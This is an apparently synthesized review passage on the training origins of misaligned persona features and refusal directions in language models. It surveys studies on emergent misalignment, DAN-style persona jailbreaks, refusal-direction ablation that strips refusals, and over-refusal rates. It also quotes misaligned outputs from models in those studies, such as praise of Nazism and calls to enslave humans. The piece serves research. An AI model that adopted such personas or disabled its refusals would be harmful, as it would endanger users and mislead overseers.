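# Where misaligned personas and refusal come from in the training of language models

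## What persona features and refusal directions are, and how their origins are studied

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT run on language models, neural networks that write text one word or word fragment at a time. Researchers have found patterns of activity inside these networks that correspond to malicious characters, and other patterns that control whether the model refuses a harmful request. One view is that the network acquires the characters in the first stage of training, when it learns from a vast body of human writing, and refusal in the later stages that turn it into an assistant. Another view is that refusal, too, is already present when the first stage ends. Knowing which view is right would help developers decide which stage to change if they want a different result, and judge whether findings about the early network still apply to the finished assistant. It would also help in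 assessing a broader conjecture, that refusal is a surface layer over a deeper ordering of characters from good to bad.

### How a base model becomes a chat model

Training begins with pretraining, in which the network predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) in text from the web, books and other sources. Each error slightly adjusts the network's weights. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has no fixed role. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives an example. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the 2009 calendar, much as a scraped web page might. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model that started from that base, answered with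 two sentences about Bush and his terms in office.

Chat training covers everything between those two models. In the open recipes that much of this research relies on, it has three stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect example conversations and train the model, still by predicting text token by token, to reproduce the assistant's side. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same request, one of which a person or another model preferred. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, which gives the model evidence about what to avoid that imitation does not supply. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) sets tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems, and strengthens whatever behaviour led to correct answers. Refusals often enter this process as harmful requests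 paired with refusing replies, as *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) describes, and preference pairs can then favour refusing over complying.

Much of the stage-by-stage evidence comes from OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, because the institute publishes checkpoints, copies of the network as it stood after each stage. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the second generation, gives the order as SFT, DPO, RLVR. A verbal habit that looks like part of an assistant's character can come from a detail of the training examples. For two of the OLMo 2 model sizes, the developers removed SFT instructions that mentioned a date cutoff because they had noticed a link between those instructions and answers that opened with "As an AI language model".

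### Activations and directions

While a model processes a prompt, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. The smallest OLMo 2 model, which has about one billion parameters, has 16 layers, and each activation has 2,048 numbers. The activation at a given token can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones, so the activation at the last token before the answer can contain a summary of the whole request.

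An activation of 2,048 numbers is a point in a space of 2,048 dimensions, and one can ask along which line the points for two kinds of prompt differ. The simplest method is the difference in means. Average the activations for harmful requests, average those for harmless requests, and subtract:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

The vector $r$ gives a direction. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers intervene on the activation $x$ while the model is running. Steering adds a multiple of the direction:

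$$x' = x + c\,r$$

Ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along it. With $\hat r = r/\lVert r\rVert$, the same direction at length one, the formula is

$$x' = x - (\hat r \cdot x)\,\hat r$$

A two-dimensional example shows what these operations do. Suppose the activations for harmful requests average (3, 1) and those for harmless requests average (1, 1). The difference is $r$ = (2, 0), and $\hat r$ = (1, 0). If a harmless request has activation (1.5, 2), steering with $c$ = 1 moves it to (3.5, 2), further along the line than the average harmful request. Ablation moves it to (0, 2). Both operations leave the second number unchanged, and that number may represent anything else, such as the topic or the language. Ablation doesn't quite make a harmful request look harmless, because it sets the first number to 0 for every request, while the harmless average is 1. Harmful and harmless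 requests then no longer differ in that number.

Whether steering or ablation changes behaviour depends on how the rest of the network uses these numbers. If a model refuses whenever the first number exceeds 2, then steering produces a refusal and ablation prevents one. If refusal depends only on the second number, neither intervention affects it, even though $r$ separates the two groups of requests perfectly. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), which compares six base models with their chat versions, states the general rule that the effect of steering depends on the angle between the steering direction and the boundary at which the model's answer switches.

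### The refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) applied this method to 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded activations at the template tokens, the fixed markers between the user's message and the assistant's answer. Each combination of layer and marker position yielded one candidate vector. They tested the candidates on a separate set of instructions and kept the one that best stopped refusals when ablated and caused them when added, while otherwise having little effect on the model.

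In each model, ablating a single direction at every layer cut refusals on 100 harmful requests, and adding it at one layer made the model refuse ordinary requests. With the direction added, Gemma 7B, a chat model from Google, refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

That reply suggests an ambiguity the researchers acknowledged. They called their result an existence proof and wrote that the direction might stand for "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. They could not tell because the procedure starts from a difference between two kinds of request and then keeps the version of that difference that controls refusal. A model that seldom refuses provides much less refusal behavior to select on, so the resulting direction mostly reflects the difference between the requests. Labunets cites later work showing that refusal involves several independent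 directions, so the "single" direction in the 2024 result is best taken to mean that one direction is enough to switch refusal on and off in those models.

The scoring was also fairly crude, since an answer counted as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". The second phrase is close to the opening that the OLMo 2 developers had linked to date cutoffs in their data. Arditi and colleagues knew that phrase matching has limits, so they added a second score from a separate model that judged whether the answer was harmful.

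### Persona vectors, SAE features and emergent misalignment

Research on personas applies the same subtraction to different material. A persona here is a consistent character or disposition that a model can express. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the term has no precise definition and that the literature uses it interchangeably with "trait", "role" and "character". To make it workable, they give each persona a written description and a scoring guide.

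Their procedure adapts a method that others had built for chat models so that it works on base models. For the persona they call "evil", one prompt describes a character named Alex who intends to cause harm, and a contrasting prompt describes a harmless Alex. Both prompts then present a situation, such as Alex finding a neighbour's lost wallet, and the model continues the text. A second model scores each continuation from 0 to 100 for how strongly it expresses the trait and, separately, for coherence. The researchers discard continuations that fall below the threshold on either score. To get the persona vector, they average the activations over the tokens that the model itself wrote, then subtract the average for the opposite trait from the average for the trait.

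A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions without anyone choosing a contrast in advance. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of parts,

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i\,d_i$$

where $b$ is a constant, each $d_i$ is a direction, and only a few of the strengths $f_i$ differ from zero at any one token. Each part is an SAE feature. Researchers work out what a feature stands for by looking at the passages on which it is most active, and they test what it does by steering with $d_i$. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained an SAE with about 2.1 million features for OpenAI's model GPT-4o; among them is the toxic persona feature, the one with the strongest control over the behaviour that the next paragraph describes. When they steered, they adjusted the strength so that no more than 10% of answers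 became incoherent, since a large enough push along almost any direction will break a model's output. They fitted the SAE to activations on pretraining text because they expected the important representations to form in pretraining. That is a sensible bet, but a tool fitted to such text will tend to find features that are active on such text, and this alone cannot date them.

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad answers. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a set of questions unrelated to code, including praise for Nazi ideology and assertions that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave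 none. The rate reached about 50% with the later GPT-4.1. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user in the examples had asked for it, for instance for teaching. Betley and colleagues infer that the model generalises from the assistant's apparent intent in the examples more than from the code itself.

Measured rates of misalignment depend on the grading criteria. Wang and colleagues call an answer misaligned if it shows malicious intent to harm or control humans or promotes illegal or unethical acts, but they don't count a wish for more power on its own. Their grader is stricter than the one Betley's group used, so the two groups' percentages are not directly comparable.

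### Why the two measurements can mislead about dates

Researchers compute a refusal direction from a model's activations as it reads existing requests, before it answers. They compute a persona vector from its activations as it writes responses that show the trait, so the method fails until the model can write coherent prose in character. It can therefore date personas too late, which is why Moskvoretskii and colleagues call their own dates conservative. The refusal method can date refusal too early, because any model that can tell a request for a weapon from a request for a recipe will show some difference between harmful and harmless prompts, even if it never refuses anything. Comparing the two sets of dates directly would make refusal seem to emerge earlier, relative to personas, than it does.

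Another bias has the opposite effect. Arditi and colleagues took their activations at the template tokens, which seldom or never appear in a base model's training data. Laubrock, summarising earlier comparisons of base and chat models, reports evidence that much of what chat training adds is concentrated at those tokens. A direction taken from them may look like a product of chat training partly because of where it was measured. Anyone who repeats the measurement in a base model also has to choose another position, which makes the comparison less exact.

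### Comparing one stage with the next

Researchers can use published checkpoints to repeat a measurement after every training stage. Labunets does this for the smallest OLMo 2 model, separately measuring four quantities that need not change together: how often the model refuses, how long the harmful-minus-harmless vector is, how closely that vector aligns with the final direction, and how much ablation changes the model's behavior.

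A transfer test takes a direction from one checkpoint and steers or ablates it in another. If a vector from the base model still makes the chat model malicious, then chat training has preserved something that the vector picks out. Moskvoretskii and colleagues measure the effect as the target model's trait score with steering minus its score without. The size of activations changes a good deal over training, so a push that is large at one checkpoint could be trivial at another. To correct for this they rescale it:

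$$h' = h + c\,\mu\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

Here $h$ is the activation in the steered model, $v$ is the persona vector, and $\mu$ is the typical length of an activation in that model. With $c$ = 0.5, steering shifts $h$ by half the length of a typical activation, whichever checkpoint $v$ came from.

Even a complete series of checkpoints does not establish what caused a change. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) follows a larger, seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on a task of recalling information from its prompt. Failures fell from 194 in 400 to 58 after SFT, 49 after DPO and 48 after RLVR. The accuracy of a probe, a simple classifier that tries to extract the right answer from the activations, rose from 0.787 to 0.953 during SFT, then levelled off. The paper does not conclude that SFT created the representation, because the comparison does not establish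 which stage formed it and the stages differ in their data as well as their objectives. In a separate run of reinforcement learning on code, recall fell from 0.590 to 0.510 over 2,400 steps while the probe showed no trend.

Retraining under controlled conditions gives firmer evidence. Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled examples of human and AI writing to otherwise identical fine-tuning data. The model's judgements of authorship moved in the direction the labels implied, while probe results on the passages themselves changed little. Since only the added examples differed, they must have caused the shift. Such experiments require far more resources than downloading checkpoints, especially when studying pretraining, and most claims about origins are based on downloaded checkpoints.

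### Four senses of "already present"

The claim that refusal or a malicious persona is already present in a base model can mean four things, and each needs its own test.

| Sense | Test | For refusal | For a malicious persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model represents the content | A probe on the activations | Activations separate harmful from harmless requests | Activations separate cruel from kind speech |
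| A similar direction exists | Compute the direction in the base and the chat model and compare the angle | The harmful-minus-harmless difference points roughly the same way in both | The trait-minus-opposite difference does |
| The direction has an effect | Steering or ablation | Adding it makes the model decline requests | Adding it makes the model's text malicious |
| The behaviour appears unprompted | Ordinary output, with no intervention | The model declines harmful requests | The model gives malicious answers to neutral questions |

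A model can represent a distinction without using it in its answers. Laubrock tested whether models could judge statements true or false, including negated statements. Probes of the activations recovered the truth with perfect or near-perfect accuracy in every model, but several base models did not use this information in their answers until they had chat training. Laubrock also tested whether models could tell if a person or an AI had written a German text. The activations again contained the information, but chat training made the answers worse on average. A base model that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones may therefore not refuse the harmful ones, and if it starts to refuse after chat training, it may be using a distinction it already represented.

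Researchers usually report the similarity between two directions as a cosine, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In 2,048 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. A cosine of 0.3 would be far above that chance level, but the directions would still be about 73 degrees apart. The true chance level is probably higher, because real activations cluster in some parts of the space. A cosine also doesn't measure whether either model uses the direction.

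Steering can show whether a direction affects behavior, but the conclusion depends on which model researchers steer. If a direction from the base model produces refusals in the chat model, the chat model has mechanisms that respond to a direction that existed before chat training. The base model may not have had those mechanisms. To show that it did, researchers have to steer the base model itself and observe refusals. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also steer with random and shuffled vectors to check whether any vector of the same size would have the same effect.

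Unprompted behaviour is the most demanding of the four and the hardest to define for a base model, because everything the model writes depends on the text it is continuing. A workable definition is that the prompt neither describes the character nor tells the model to refuse, and that nobody has added a steering vector. Moskvoretskii and colleagues report a weaker test, the "pass rate", which is the share of continuations that express a trait when the prompt asks for it. They find that it does not track how well the vector steers. Framing may matter even more for refusal. A base model could plausibly decline a request placed in a transcript between a user and a polite assistant, but continue the text when given the same request on its own, so a base model's refusal rate means little without the prompt that produced it.

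## The case that misaligned personas are learned in pretraining

According to this argument, a network learns to represent cruel characters as well as kind ones during pretraining because doing so helps it predict text. Web pages and books contain speakers whose dispositions stay fairly constant. A con man in a novel keeps lying, and an abusive forum poster keeps insulting people, so a network that can infer what kind of person is speaking will better predict that person's next words. Chat training then teaches the model to speak as one character, the helpful assistant, without removing the others. On this view, emergent misalignment occurs when training on a few thousand bad answers makes one of the other characters more active. Marks, Lindsey and Olah published a general version of the idea, the "persona selection model", on the blog of the AI company Anthropic in 2026, and Moskvoretskii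 and colleagues took it as a starting point for their study of checkpoints.

If misaligned personas are learned in pretraining, researchers should find the directions behind emergent misalignment in the base model's activations. These directions should become usable at some point during pretraining and still work after chat training.

### How the search in GPT-4o found the toxic persona feature

Wang and colleagues looked for these directions by comparing GPT-4o before and after training on bad advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each question, it also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer. Fine-tuning on wrong answers in any field made the model broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not. One model fine-tuned only on wrong advice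 about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when a user asked for quick ways to make money.

The search used the SAE with 2.1 million features. The researchers ran it on the original GPT-4o and nine misaligned versions, eight trained on obviously wrong advice and one on insecure code. Each model processed the same 44 test prompts, such as "If you were ruler of the world, what are some things you'd do?" The researchers ranked the features by how much their average activity increased from the original model to the misaligned ones, and kept the top 1,000. A feature's number is its rank, so feature #10 had the tenth-largest increase.

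Next they steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 features, using a steering vector 0.4 times as long as a typical activation, and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment. For each of those 40, they tried fifteen strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and used the highest that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. The final set was the ten features that produced the most misalignment under that limit. None of the nine features that had risen more than #10 is in this set, so the increase alone would not have singled out #10. Steering the misaligned models in the opposite direction with these ten features reduced their misalignment.

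Feature #10, which had the strongest effect, is the toxic persona feature. In web text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. One comes from a transcript of German airmen in the Second World War joking about shelling mansions on a mountainside. In chatbot conversations, it is most active on offensive material and jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get a model to ignore its restrictions.

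To test whether the feature tracks characters specifically, the researchers collected 15,000 jailbreak prompts and had another model pick out those that describe a transgressive persona for the assistant to adopt. Other jailbreaks might present a harmful request as historical research or as part of a novel. A randomly chosen persona jailbreak activates feature #10 more strongly than a random ordinary request about 96% of the time, and more strongly than a random jailbreak of another kind about 93% of the time. When the researchers steered GPT-4o with the feature, it answered like a comically evil character who wished for unlimited control over people's lives.

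Most of the other nine features respond to sarcasm, satire or fiction. Feature #89, for example, stays active through long passages of sarcastic bad advice, and #55 responds to sarcastic remarks by fictional characters. So the "misaligned personas" that this search found include sarcastic characters as well as villains. That makes sense when the training data is full of bad advice, because people who write obviously terrible advice on the web are often joking.

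According to an appendix to the paper, the researchers trained the SAE on the activations of the GPT-4o base model, before any chat training, as it processed about 136 billion tokens of pretraining text. They then applied the SAE unchanged to the chat model. The toxic persona feature is therefore a direction that the base model already used when it processed speech by unpleasant people. This is stronger evidence for a pretraining origin than the choice of text alone, because an SAE trained on the chat model's activations on the same text could have picked up directions that chat training had added.

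An SAE fitted to the base model has no feature for a direction that chat training created from nothing, so this search could not have found one. The result shows that directions from pretraining are enough to switch the behaviour on in the chat model, and that pushing against them reduces it, but chat training may also have contributed. The researchers tested the feature's content in the base model but steered only chat models, so they tested its effect only in the assistant.

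### Why bad advice would strengthen an existing character

Wang and colleagues suggest that narrow training activates these features because fine-tuning changes the model in whatever way makes the example answers more probable. A malicious or sarcastic character is more likely than a helpful assistant to give bad advice, so making that character more active raises the probability of every bad answer in the data at once. It also brings out the character's opinions on other subjects, such as money, power and the user's marriage.

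A toy calculation shows how strong this pressure could be. Suppose the model's answers are a weighted mixture of what its characters would say:

$$p(\text{answer}) = \sum_k w_k\, p_k(\text{answer})$$

Suppose a model is a mixture of two characters. A helpful one has weight 0.99 and gives a certain piece of bad advice with probability 0.001, and a malicious one has weight 0.01 and gives it with probability 0.5. The model then gives the bad advice with probability about 0.006. If training raises the malicious character's weight to 0.5, the probability rises to about 0.25, roughly forty times as high, although neither character's behavior has changed. A real network doesn't store a list of weights like this, but the example shows why strengthening a character that already exists can be easier than learning thousands of separate errors.

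The researchers tested part of this explanation by steering the original GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature and measuring how well it predicted the answers in each fine-tuning dataset. Steering improved its predictions on every dataset of incorrect advice and worsened them on almost all the datasets of correct advice. So activating the feature alone helps the model fit the incorrect advice. The researchers still say it is unclear how fine-tuning activates the feature, because training doesn't always make a change that would help.

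Other results fit the idea that the feature reflects more than damage to the model. When the researchers mixed correct and incorrect data, the toxic persona feature became more active with as little as 5% incorrect data, while the misalignment score was still zero. The score began to rise at between 25% and 75% incorrect data, depending on the subject. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers written by people, good or bad, the model began to ramble and some of its rambling counted as misaligned, but the feature was not very active.

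A possible objection to all the fine-tuning experiments is that fine-tuning might have copied a misaligned persona into a model that did not have one. The bad answers came from a language model instructed to be wrong, and thousands of such answers contain a great deal of information about whatever character wrote them. The argument from reinforcement learning addresses this objection. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and receives only a score for each, which leaves much less room for copying a persona.

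Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini in this way, with a grader that gave higher scores to inaccurate answers about health, law or cars, or to insecure code. In many of these cases, the model became misaligned on the unrelated test questions, and the effect was stronger in a helpful-only version. The researchers conclude that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because training can draw on a representation the model already has. The reasoning the models wrote before answering gives some support to this. After being rewarded for wrong answers, the models more often mentioned an alternative persona, such as a "bad boy" persona, "AntiGPT" or "DAN" ("Do Anything Now", a well-known jailbreak character).

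A reward is a single number per answer and can't describe a character, so most of the character's content must have been in the model before training on the bad rewards began. But o3-mini had already gone through chat training and earlier reinforcement learning by then, so that content could have come from either pretraining or chat training.

### A replication in smaller open models

Others reached similar findings without access to OpenAI's models. Arditi, the first author of the refusal-direction paper, was already working on the question with Chen when they learned of the GPT-4o study. In *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, Arditi and Chen (2025) fine-tuned two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on bad medical advice. They measured how fine-tuning changed the average activation just before the answer, and selected the 200 SAE features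 whose directions were closest to that of the change.

In Llama, the researchers found a feature that responds to DAN prompts asking the assistant to be evil. When steered with it, the model expressed a wish for a nuclear disaster. In Qwen, they found one feature for fictional villains such as Sauron and another for cruelty. Ablating ten selected features at a single layer considerably lowered the rate of misaligned answers in both models, though not to zero. To the researchers' surprise, the features also became more active after training on good medical advice, though less so. They suggest, with very low confidence, that chat training strongly suppresses such features and that any further training may slightly weaken that suppression.

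The replication supports the claim that persona features drive emergent misalignment, but it provides little evidence about when they form, because Arditi and Chen trained their SAEs on the chat models. One of their side experiments even provides some evidence against the features forming in pretraining. They trained four SAEs on Llama with different mixtures of text, and the one trained only on pretraining text found substantially fewer features relevant to misalignment than those also trained on chat data. If villains in web text fully explained these features, one might expect pretraining text to be enough to find them.

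The small size of Arditi and Chen's SAEs could also explain this result. The SAEs had about 131,000 features, one-sixteenth as many as the GPT-4o SAE, and were trained on less than a hundredth as many tokens. A small SAE keeps only directions that are common in its training text, and directions related to an assistant's behavior will be more common in chat data. They call the comparison preliminary. The comparison still leaves open the possibility that some of the relevant features represent the assistant behaving badly and took their present form in chat training.

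### When persona vectors first become usable

Neither study can show when in pretraining a persona appears, because nobody outside the developers has GPT-4o's or Llama's intermediate checkpoints. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used OLMo-3-7B, for which the Allen Institute published checkpoints throughout pretraining. They studied 17 checkpoints, from 4.2 billion to 6.1 trillion tokens, including 11 from the first 210 billion tokens, where they expected the most change. At each checkpoint they extracted vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous), then steered the same checkpoint with these vectors on 20 neutral prompts that they had not used for extraction.

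The first checkpoint to yield usable vectors came at 0.22% of pretraining, after about 13 billion tokens. By then, the evil vector had reached roughly its full steering strength. At 21 billion tokens, the researchers gave the model the opening "If Alex had to deal with competitors in business". Without steering, the model wrote that Alex would produce things nobody else could. With the evil vector added, it wrote that the only way to get rid of the competitors was to kill them.

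The GPT-4o study lacks this test. The steered model is a very early base model, so the effect cannot depend on anything that chat training added. Random vectors of the same size, and same-sized vectors built after shuffling the labels for trait and opposite, changed the trait scores only slightly, while the real vectors had effects three to ten times as large.

Not every trait appears this early. Evil, sycophancy and impoliteness were all fairly easy to steer by 21 billion tokens, but humour had barely emerged in OLMo-3 by the end of pretraining. The researchers suggest that traits appear earlier when they are more common and simpler in the training text. Humour requires a sense of context that a model lacks early in pretraining, whereas the malice that counts as "evil" here can be quite crude.

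The kind of evil the vector captures also changes as training continues. The researchers sorted the evil continuations by motive, using four categories from the psychologist Roy Baumeister: harm as a means to an end, retaliation for a wounded ego, harm in the service of an ideal, and sadism. Harm as a means was common and the ego and idealist motives were rare throughout, but sadism increased early in training. The evil direction that is usable at 0.22% is therefore an early, incomplete version of the persona.

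The effects are moderate. In the final base model, steering with the evil vector raised the average evil score on the standard prompts by about 11 points, from a baseline of 1.5 on a 100-point scale. Individual results had a standard deviation of more than 26 points, so some continuations probably became very evil while many hardly changed.

### Whether the early vectors survive chat training

Moskvoretskii and colleagues then applied vectors from each base checkpoint to the finished chat model. Even vectors from early checkpoints steered it, and those from later checkpoints tended to steer it more strongly. They conclude that the chat model inherits the persona directions from the base model rather than learning them during chat training.

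This seems at first to conflict with their measurement that the earliest vectors have a cosine of only about 0.3 with the vector from the end of pretraining. With a push of 0.55 times the typical activation length, the setting they used for evil in the chat model, an early vector moves the activation by about 0.17 typical lengths along the final direction and about 0.52 at right angles to it. Either the small part along the final direction is enough to make the model more malicious, or some of the rest also contributes.

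A further experiment favours the second possibility. The researchers extracted evil vectors from the final base model using descriptions of Alex, dialogues and short stories. These vectors had cosines below 0.5 with one another, yet each raised the evil score on all three kinds of prompt, and eight of the nine combinations were statistically significant. "Evil" in this model therefore appears to be a region containing several effective directions rather than a single direction. This makes a low cosine between an early vector and a late one less of a problem for the claim that something survives, but the low cosine still counts against the researchers' stronger summary that "the same direction persists" through all the later stages. The evidence better supports the weaker claim that early vectors remain useful in later stages.

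Chat training changes how strongly these vectors affect the model. SFT mainly reduced the effect of the impolite vector, DPO reduced the effects of the evil and sycophantic vectors, and RLVR changed little further. This pattern is plausible because SFT examples are polite and DPO is the first stage that shows the model answers to avoid. The evil vector, however, had more effect after SFT than before. The researchers attribute this to easier extraction from a model that follows instructions, but that explanation does not fit the transfer test, where the vector came from the base model. The change in prompt format may have contributed, because they tested the base model on plain text and the chat models in chat format. The comparison between the SFT and DPO models is more reliable because both received the chat format.

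### The second model, and what the method leaves out

To test whether the findings were specific to OLMo-3, Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated the study on Apertus-8B, a multilingual model trained on different data with a different recipe. Its earliest public checkpoint is from 210 billion tokens, or 1.4% of pretraining. Persona vectors already worked at that point, which is consistent with an early onset but cannot confirm the 0.22% figure. Humour was easier to steer in Apertus than in OLMo-3.

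The replication in Apertus is weakest for evil, the trait most relevant here. Early vectors for impoliteness and sycophancy still steered the Apertus chat model, but evil vectors from before 13 trillion of the about 15 trillion training tokens had almost no effect. Apertus vectors change direction less over training than OLMo-3's do, so a larger change in direction doesn't obviously explain this result, and the paper offers no explanation. The evidence that a malicious persona's direction from early pretraining still works in the finished assistant therefore comes from only one model, OLMo-3.

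The study has other limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. It covers four traits and two model families, and a language model scored all the answers. Two people checked a sample of its judgements and agreed with it 91% of the time, but the sample contained only clear cases, in which one continuation scored above 70 and the other below 20. The researchers chose steering strengths separately for each trait and model, so effect sizes are hard to compare across traits and models.

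A larger gap in the evidence is that nobody has shown that the evil vector at 13 billion tokens is an earlier form of the feature that drives emergent misalignment. Moskvoretskii and colleagues never trained OLMo-3 on bad advice, and Wang and colleagues could not examine GPT-4o before the end of its pretraining. A connection is likely, because the vector and the feature have similar content and each can make a model malicious. To establish it, someone would have to induce emergent misalignment in an OLMo chat model, find the direction responsible, and trace it back through the checkpoints.

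### Two tests of whether the persona exists beforehand

Two papers from 2026 study the connection between emergent misalignment and an existing persona by starting from the persona. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) extracted a candidate structure from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any training on bad advice, then tested whether such training depends on it. He had the model generate a response once, then recorded its activations as it processed that response after each of two introductions, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious. Because the words of the response are identical, the difference in activations reflects only the model's representation of the speaker.

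Nadaf did this in four fields, including code and extreme sports, and kept a subspace of the four most important directions in each. The subspaces from different fields overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would, so the model represents recklessness in much the same way whatever the topic.

He then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing the subspace from its activations at every step. The share of broadly misaligned answers was 0.0%, compared with 27.7% after normal training and 27.5% when he removed a random subspace with the same number of directions. Adding the subspace to the original model without fine-tuning also produced misaligned answers. Their share grew with the strength of the addition and reached 45.4%, while a random addition of the same size produced none.

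These effects are large and suitably controlled, and they make it hard to argue that training on bad advice creates the misaligned persona. However, the removal result is hard to interpret, because without the subspace the model also failed to learn the bad advice itself, and its misbehaviour within the training topic fell to zero. Nadaf cannot tell whether he removed a misaligned persona or the model's ability to represent any bad character. Removing the subspace after training, while the model was answering, eliminated only about a third of the misalignment.

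"Pre-existing" in the title means existing before the bad advice. Nadaf extracted the subspace from a chat model, and he says that either pretraining or chat training could have installed it. The subspace overlaps with a direction that other researchers associate with the assistant character, at a cosine of 0.565, so an origin in chat training remains possible. The overlap does not explain the effect, because taking it out before removing the subspace still left the result at 0.0%. Nadaf considers extracting the subspace again from a base model the most valuable measurement still to be made.

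Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, also worked with Qwen2.5 models, and one of their experiments bears directly on pretraining. They first distinguish between bad training undoing chat training, so that the model drifts back towards its base, and bad training strengthening a particular persona direction. They found both effects, in nearly perpendicular directions. The drift towards the base model was large but also occurred in training that didn't cause misalignment, whereas the movement along the persona direction was specific to training that did. This favours the view that bad training strengthens a particular character over the view that it merely undoes chat training.

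Their results also show that having such a persona does not determine how training will affect it. Fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code produced 3.4% misaligned answers when they trained only a small set of added weights, and 0.3% when they trained all the weights on the same data. In another experiment, they pushed a model away from the persona direction while training it on bad medical advice. Misalignment rose from about 24% to about 50%, the opposite of what Nadaf saw when he removed his subspace. Pushing a model along a direction is different from deleting that direction, and a model under a constant push may learn to compensate. Even so, training evidently does not always strengthen the persona.

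In the transplant experiment, Drake and Eberstadt took the persona direction from one model and added it to the activations of another that shared only pretraining with the first. If each model had built its persona separately in later training, one model's direction would be unlikely to have the same effect in the other. A shared effect suggests that pretraining fixed at least part of what the direction means.

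After the transplant, the receiving model gave misaligned answers 2.83% of the time (±0.26 percentage points), compared with about 1.1% for random directions of the same length. The difference is too large to be noise, but it is small compared with the 21% that training on openly bad advice produced in the same study, or Nadaf's 45.4%. Drake and Eberstadt count incoherent answers in the total, so their rates may look slightly lower than they would in other papers. Their experiments also cover only one family of models. This weak transfer is good evidence that pretraining contributed something to the misaligned persona, but later training could also have contributed a good deal.

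## The case that refusal is made in chat training

Novels and web forums are full of cruel characters, but they contain few passages in which someone asks for help and is told "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that." Chat training includes thousands of such exchanges. On this view, a base model may well recognise a dangerous request, but it has no particular tendency to refuse until developers train it on examples of refusals. Base models should then rarely refuse, and a direction that controls refusal should appear once refusals enter the training data. That direction should also depend on how the refusals are worded.

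### Refusal before and after chat training

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) make the broadest comparison of behaviour in *How I Aligned Your Model*, which tests five model families at several stages of training. They conclude that models acquire safety largely during instruction tuning, their term for chat training. They report "near-zero refusal" in base models, while the chat versions refuse reliably.

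The table gives some of their results as percentages. In each cell, the first number is for the base model and the last is for the finished chat model. If there is a middle number, it is for the developers' own SFT checkpoint. AyaRT contains harmful prompts in several languages, PolyTox contains text openings that tend to draw toxic continuations, and OR-Bench contains requests that sound harmful but are mostly harmless.

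| Model | Harmful answers (AyaRT) | Toxic text (PolyTox) | Refusals (OR-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8 → 0.8 | 48.2 → 4.4 | 2.1 → 4.6 |
| Apertus-8B | 12.2 → 1.7 → 0.7 | 45.9 → 7.8 → 4.7 | 2.1 → 81.7 → 82.6 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 5.7 → 6.8 → 2.1 | 45.9 → 13.3 → 7.0 | 3.0 → 10.1 → 52.5 |
| Qwen3.5 | 1.5 → 0.3 | 45.7 → 3.8 | 27.9 → 79.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 0.4 → 1.5 → 0.5 | 7.9 → 12.1 → 7.8 | 3.6 → 3.6 → 83.2 |

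The first three rows fit the conclusion, but the last column measures it only indirectly, because a good assistant should answer most OR-Bench requests. The researchers' judge model classed about 20% of those requests as harmful, so a base model that refuses 2.1% of the whole set refuses at most about a tenth of the harmful ones. By the same arithmetic, Llama's chat model refuses at most 23% of the harmful requests, so many of them are probably borderline.

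The last two rows fit less well. The Qwen3.5 base model refused more than a quarter of OR-Bench prompts. The Apertus-v1.5 base model gave almost no harmful answers on AyaRT. On XSTest, another set of safe and unsafe prompts, it refused 29.6% of the safe ones. Some recent base models evidently behave a little like assistants before any chat training.

The low refusal rates of the other base models also depend on how the researchers prompted them. On XSTest, the judge could score fewer than half of the replies from the Llama, Apertus-8B and OLMo-3 base models. Llama's base model was recorded as refusing 0% of safe prompts and complying with 0% of unsafe ones. It was probably continuing the prompts as text rather than answering them.

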